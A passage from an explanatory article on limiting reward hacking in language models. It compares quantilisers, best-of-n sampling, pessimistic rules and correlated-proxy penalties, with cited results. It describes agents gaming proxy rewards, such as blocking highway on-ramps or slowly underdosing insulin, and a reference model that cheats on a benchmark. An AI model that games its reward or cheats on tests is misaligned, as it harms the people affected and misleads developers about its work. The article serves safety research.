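The quantiliser has the lowest maximum ratio, the pessimistic rule has the lowest average ratio, and exponential weighting has the lowest KL divergence, though best-of-10's is almost the same. The safest rule therefore depends on what developers are willing to assume about the error.

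Huang and colleagues sampled 20,000 answers per prompt on school mathematics (GSM8K), parts of the MMLU knowledge test and harder mathematics problems (MATH). They used four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K with the smallest reward model and the language model Phi-3-Mini, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.4%.

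With Phi-3-Mini, the pessimistic method had a higher average than best-of-n in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences weren't statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers used the best β they found and left n at 8,192. They suspect the gap is small because answers were either right or wrong. The best strategy is then to draw evenly from the right answers, and best-of-n is already nearly optimal in that case.

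### Where the true reward turns down

Developers can't tell from a worst-case bound when a particular reward model will start to mislead them. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study how the expected true reward changes as n grows. They prove that it either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the turning point is the hacking threshold, beyond which more sampling makes the answers worse even though the scores keep rising. The true reward can also fall first and then rise.

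Suppose an answer's true reward equals its score percentile, except that the top 2% of answers are worthless. The table gives the expected true reward for best-of-n and for a quantiliser with q = 1/n.

| n | Best-of-n | Quantiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0 |

Best-of-n peaks at 0.74 with n = 7, and the quantiliser peaks at 0.80 with q = 0.2. But the quantiliser falls faster past its peak, because at q = 0.02 it keeps only the top 2% of answers, which are all worthless. Best-of-50 still returns a good answer whenever none of its 50 draws lands in that 2%. So the quantiliser does better only if developers don't set q far too low.

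Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws one answer plus a random number of further answers, averaging μ, and returns the highest-scoring one. Its only parameter to tune is μ. When scores are percentiles, its KL divergence stays within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same expected score. Its largest density ratio is μ + 1. HedgeTune searches for the hacking threshold of these methods. A single turning point makes that search easy, but developers need a trustworthy measure of true reward for at least a sample of answers.

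### Correlation as the premise

Halving every score could make both the mean squared error and the count of corrupt states large without changing which answer looks best. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead uses correlation, which does not depend on the scale of the scores. It assumes that the proxy reward has a correlation of r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commutes under ordinary driving. But an agent that maximises average speed blocks the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps never get home.

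Let g be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations, and χ² the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' shares of time in each state and action. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

(g − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

The agent must never do anything that the base policy never does, since the correlation puts no limit on the true reward there.

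Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case,

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

We can write the true reward as r times the proxy plus a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. The worst possible remainder is lowest where the agent's share of time most exceeds the base policy's, after subtracting the part of that excess that the proxy explains.

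Both formulas guarantee an improvement under the same condition, g² > (1 − r²)χ². For a quantiliser whose scores are spread evenly under the base distribution, this becomes 3q(1 − q) > 1 − r². The correlation r must then exceed 0.85 when q = 0.1, and 0.5 when q = 0.5. If r is 0.5 or less, no q guarantees an improvement over the reference model. If r = 0.9 and q = 0.2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.57 standard deviations under the earlier formula and 0.62 under the exact one.

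Laidlaw and colleagues mention quantilisers as an alternative, but their experiments compare penalties. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
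| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic measures | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The insulin task shows why penalising actions alone may fail. The proxy rewards saving money on insulin, so the agent gives slightly less of it at each step. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states the agent reaches detects this drift.

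For the language model, the two kinds of penalty are the same because the whole response counts as one action. The gap between chi-squared and KL in this test is 0.13, less than the KL method's standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds. The case for chi-squared over KL in language models is therefore mainly theoretical. The test also used a larger reward model as the "true" reward.

Liu and colleagues trained agents directly against the exact worst case on the same five tasks, and report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. They note that the penalty strength in that method is chosen using the true reward, which real developers can't see. They instead tried several values of the correlation r and kept the one with the best worst-case return, for instance 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin. A worst case computed for a correlation of 0.9 gives no guarantee if the actual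 correlation is 0.5, a problem they acknowledge.

Their evaluation also leaves out any run in which the agent does something the reference policy never did, and reports separately how often this happens. These are the runs where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. The original method still produced such runs because the network that estimates density ratios had too little training. More training greatly reduced the problem in some tasks. The guarantee therefore depends in practice on a learned estimate of the density ratio, which may be least reliable for behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows.

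### Training a quantiliser instead of sampling

Drawing ten answers for every question takes a lot of compute, so developers would rather train a model to give the chosen answer directly. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, come close to training a quantiliser. They replace each answer's score with its percentile among the reference model's answers to the same prompt, then train the model with a KL penalty of strength β.

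Because percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the optimal policy has a simple formula. An answer at percentile u (written as a fraction) gets a density ratio of

e^(u/β) / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)).

The density ratio is highest at u = 1, where it is about 1/β. With β = 0.1, no answer becomes more than about ten times as likely as under the reference policy, and the expected percentile is 0.9. Matrenok and colleagues describe the optimal policy as approximately best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1. The density ratio is capped under a KL penalty here because a percentile cannot exceed 1, however extreme the raw score is.

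The method also lets developers transform the percentile before training. Suppose the transformed reward is 1 for the top tenth of answers and 0 for the rest. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives each answer in the top tenth a density ratio just under 10 and puts 0.04% of its probability on the rest, so it is nearly identical to a quantiliser with q = 0.1.

Reaching that optimum is harder, because training adjusts the model on a finite set of answers and nothing enforces the cap outside that set. The percentiles are also rough, because the researchers estimated them from one to 20 reference answers per prompt. With three reference answers, the estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which is too coarse to identify the top tenth. Most of their best models also used weak penalties. At β = 0.003, the theoretical cap on the density ratio is 333.

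The method works well as ordinary training. On LeetCode programming problems, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for the widely used method DPO. Fine-tuning the same model on correct solutions alone, which resembles Carey's approach of imitating the best demonstrations, lowered the pass rate to 18.8%, but this would be a fair test of quantilisation only if the solutions came from the model itself. These results measure usefulness, not how often the trained model exceeds its theoretical density ratio. Sampling takes more computation per answer, but its cap on the density ratio holds by construction.

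### Is the reference model a safe starting point?

One advantage of using a language model as the base distribution is that it assigns a probability to every possible text, so nobody has to decide what counts as one option. A cap on the density ratio limits the combined probability of all the ways of writing the same security flaw, as it did for the 99 showers.

However, the guarantee depends on how well the reference model behaves. If that model cheats in 11% of its attempts, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on CheatBench, and cheating always gets the top score, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 cheats every time and best-of-10 cheats 69% of the time. If the reference model cheats in only 0.8% of its attempts, both methods cheat about 8% of the time.

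A better ranking would help, but some evaluators can't produce one. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Neither a different threshold nor more samples can then separate them, as with the copied source code.

Repeated training also weakens the guarantee. According to Matrenok and colleagues, the developers of the Llama 3 models ran several rounds of DPO, using the latest model as the reference for each round. If each round allows a density ratio of up to 10, three rounds allow up to 1,000 relative to the original model. To keep the original guarantee, developers must measure the total change from the first reference model or check each new reference model as thoroughly as the first.

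Such checks must cover each kind of task separately, because a reward model with a small average error across all prompts may still be badly wrong on a few. To keep harmful answers below 1% at q = 0.1, developers need a reference model that produces such answers less than 0.1% of the time. As with corrupt states, confirming such a low rate takes about 3,000 checks that find no harmful answer, made by people or tools that can recognise the harm.
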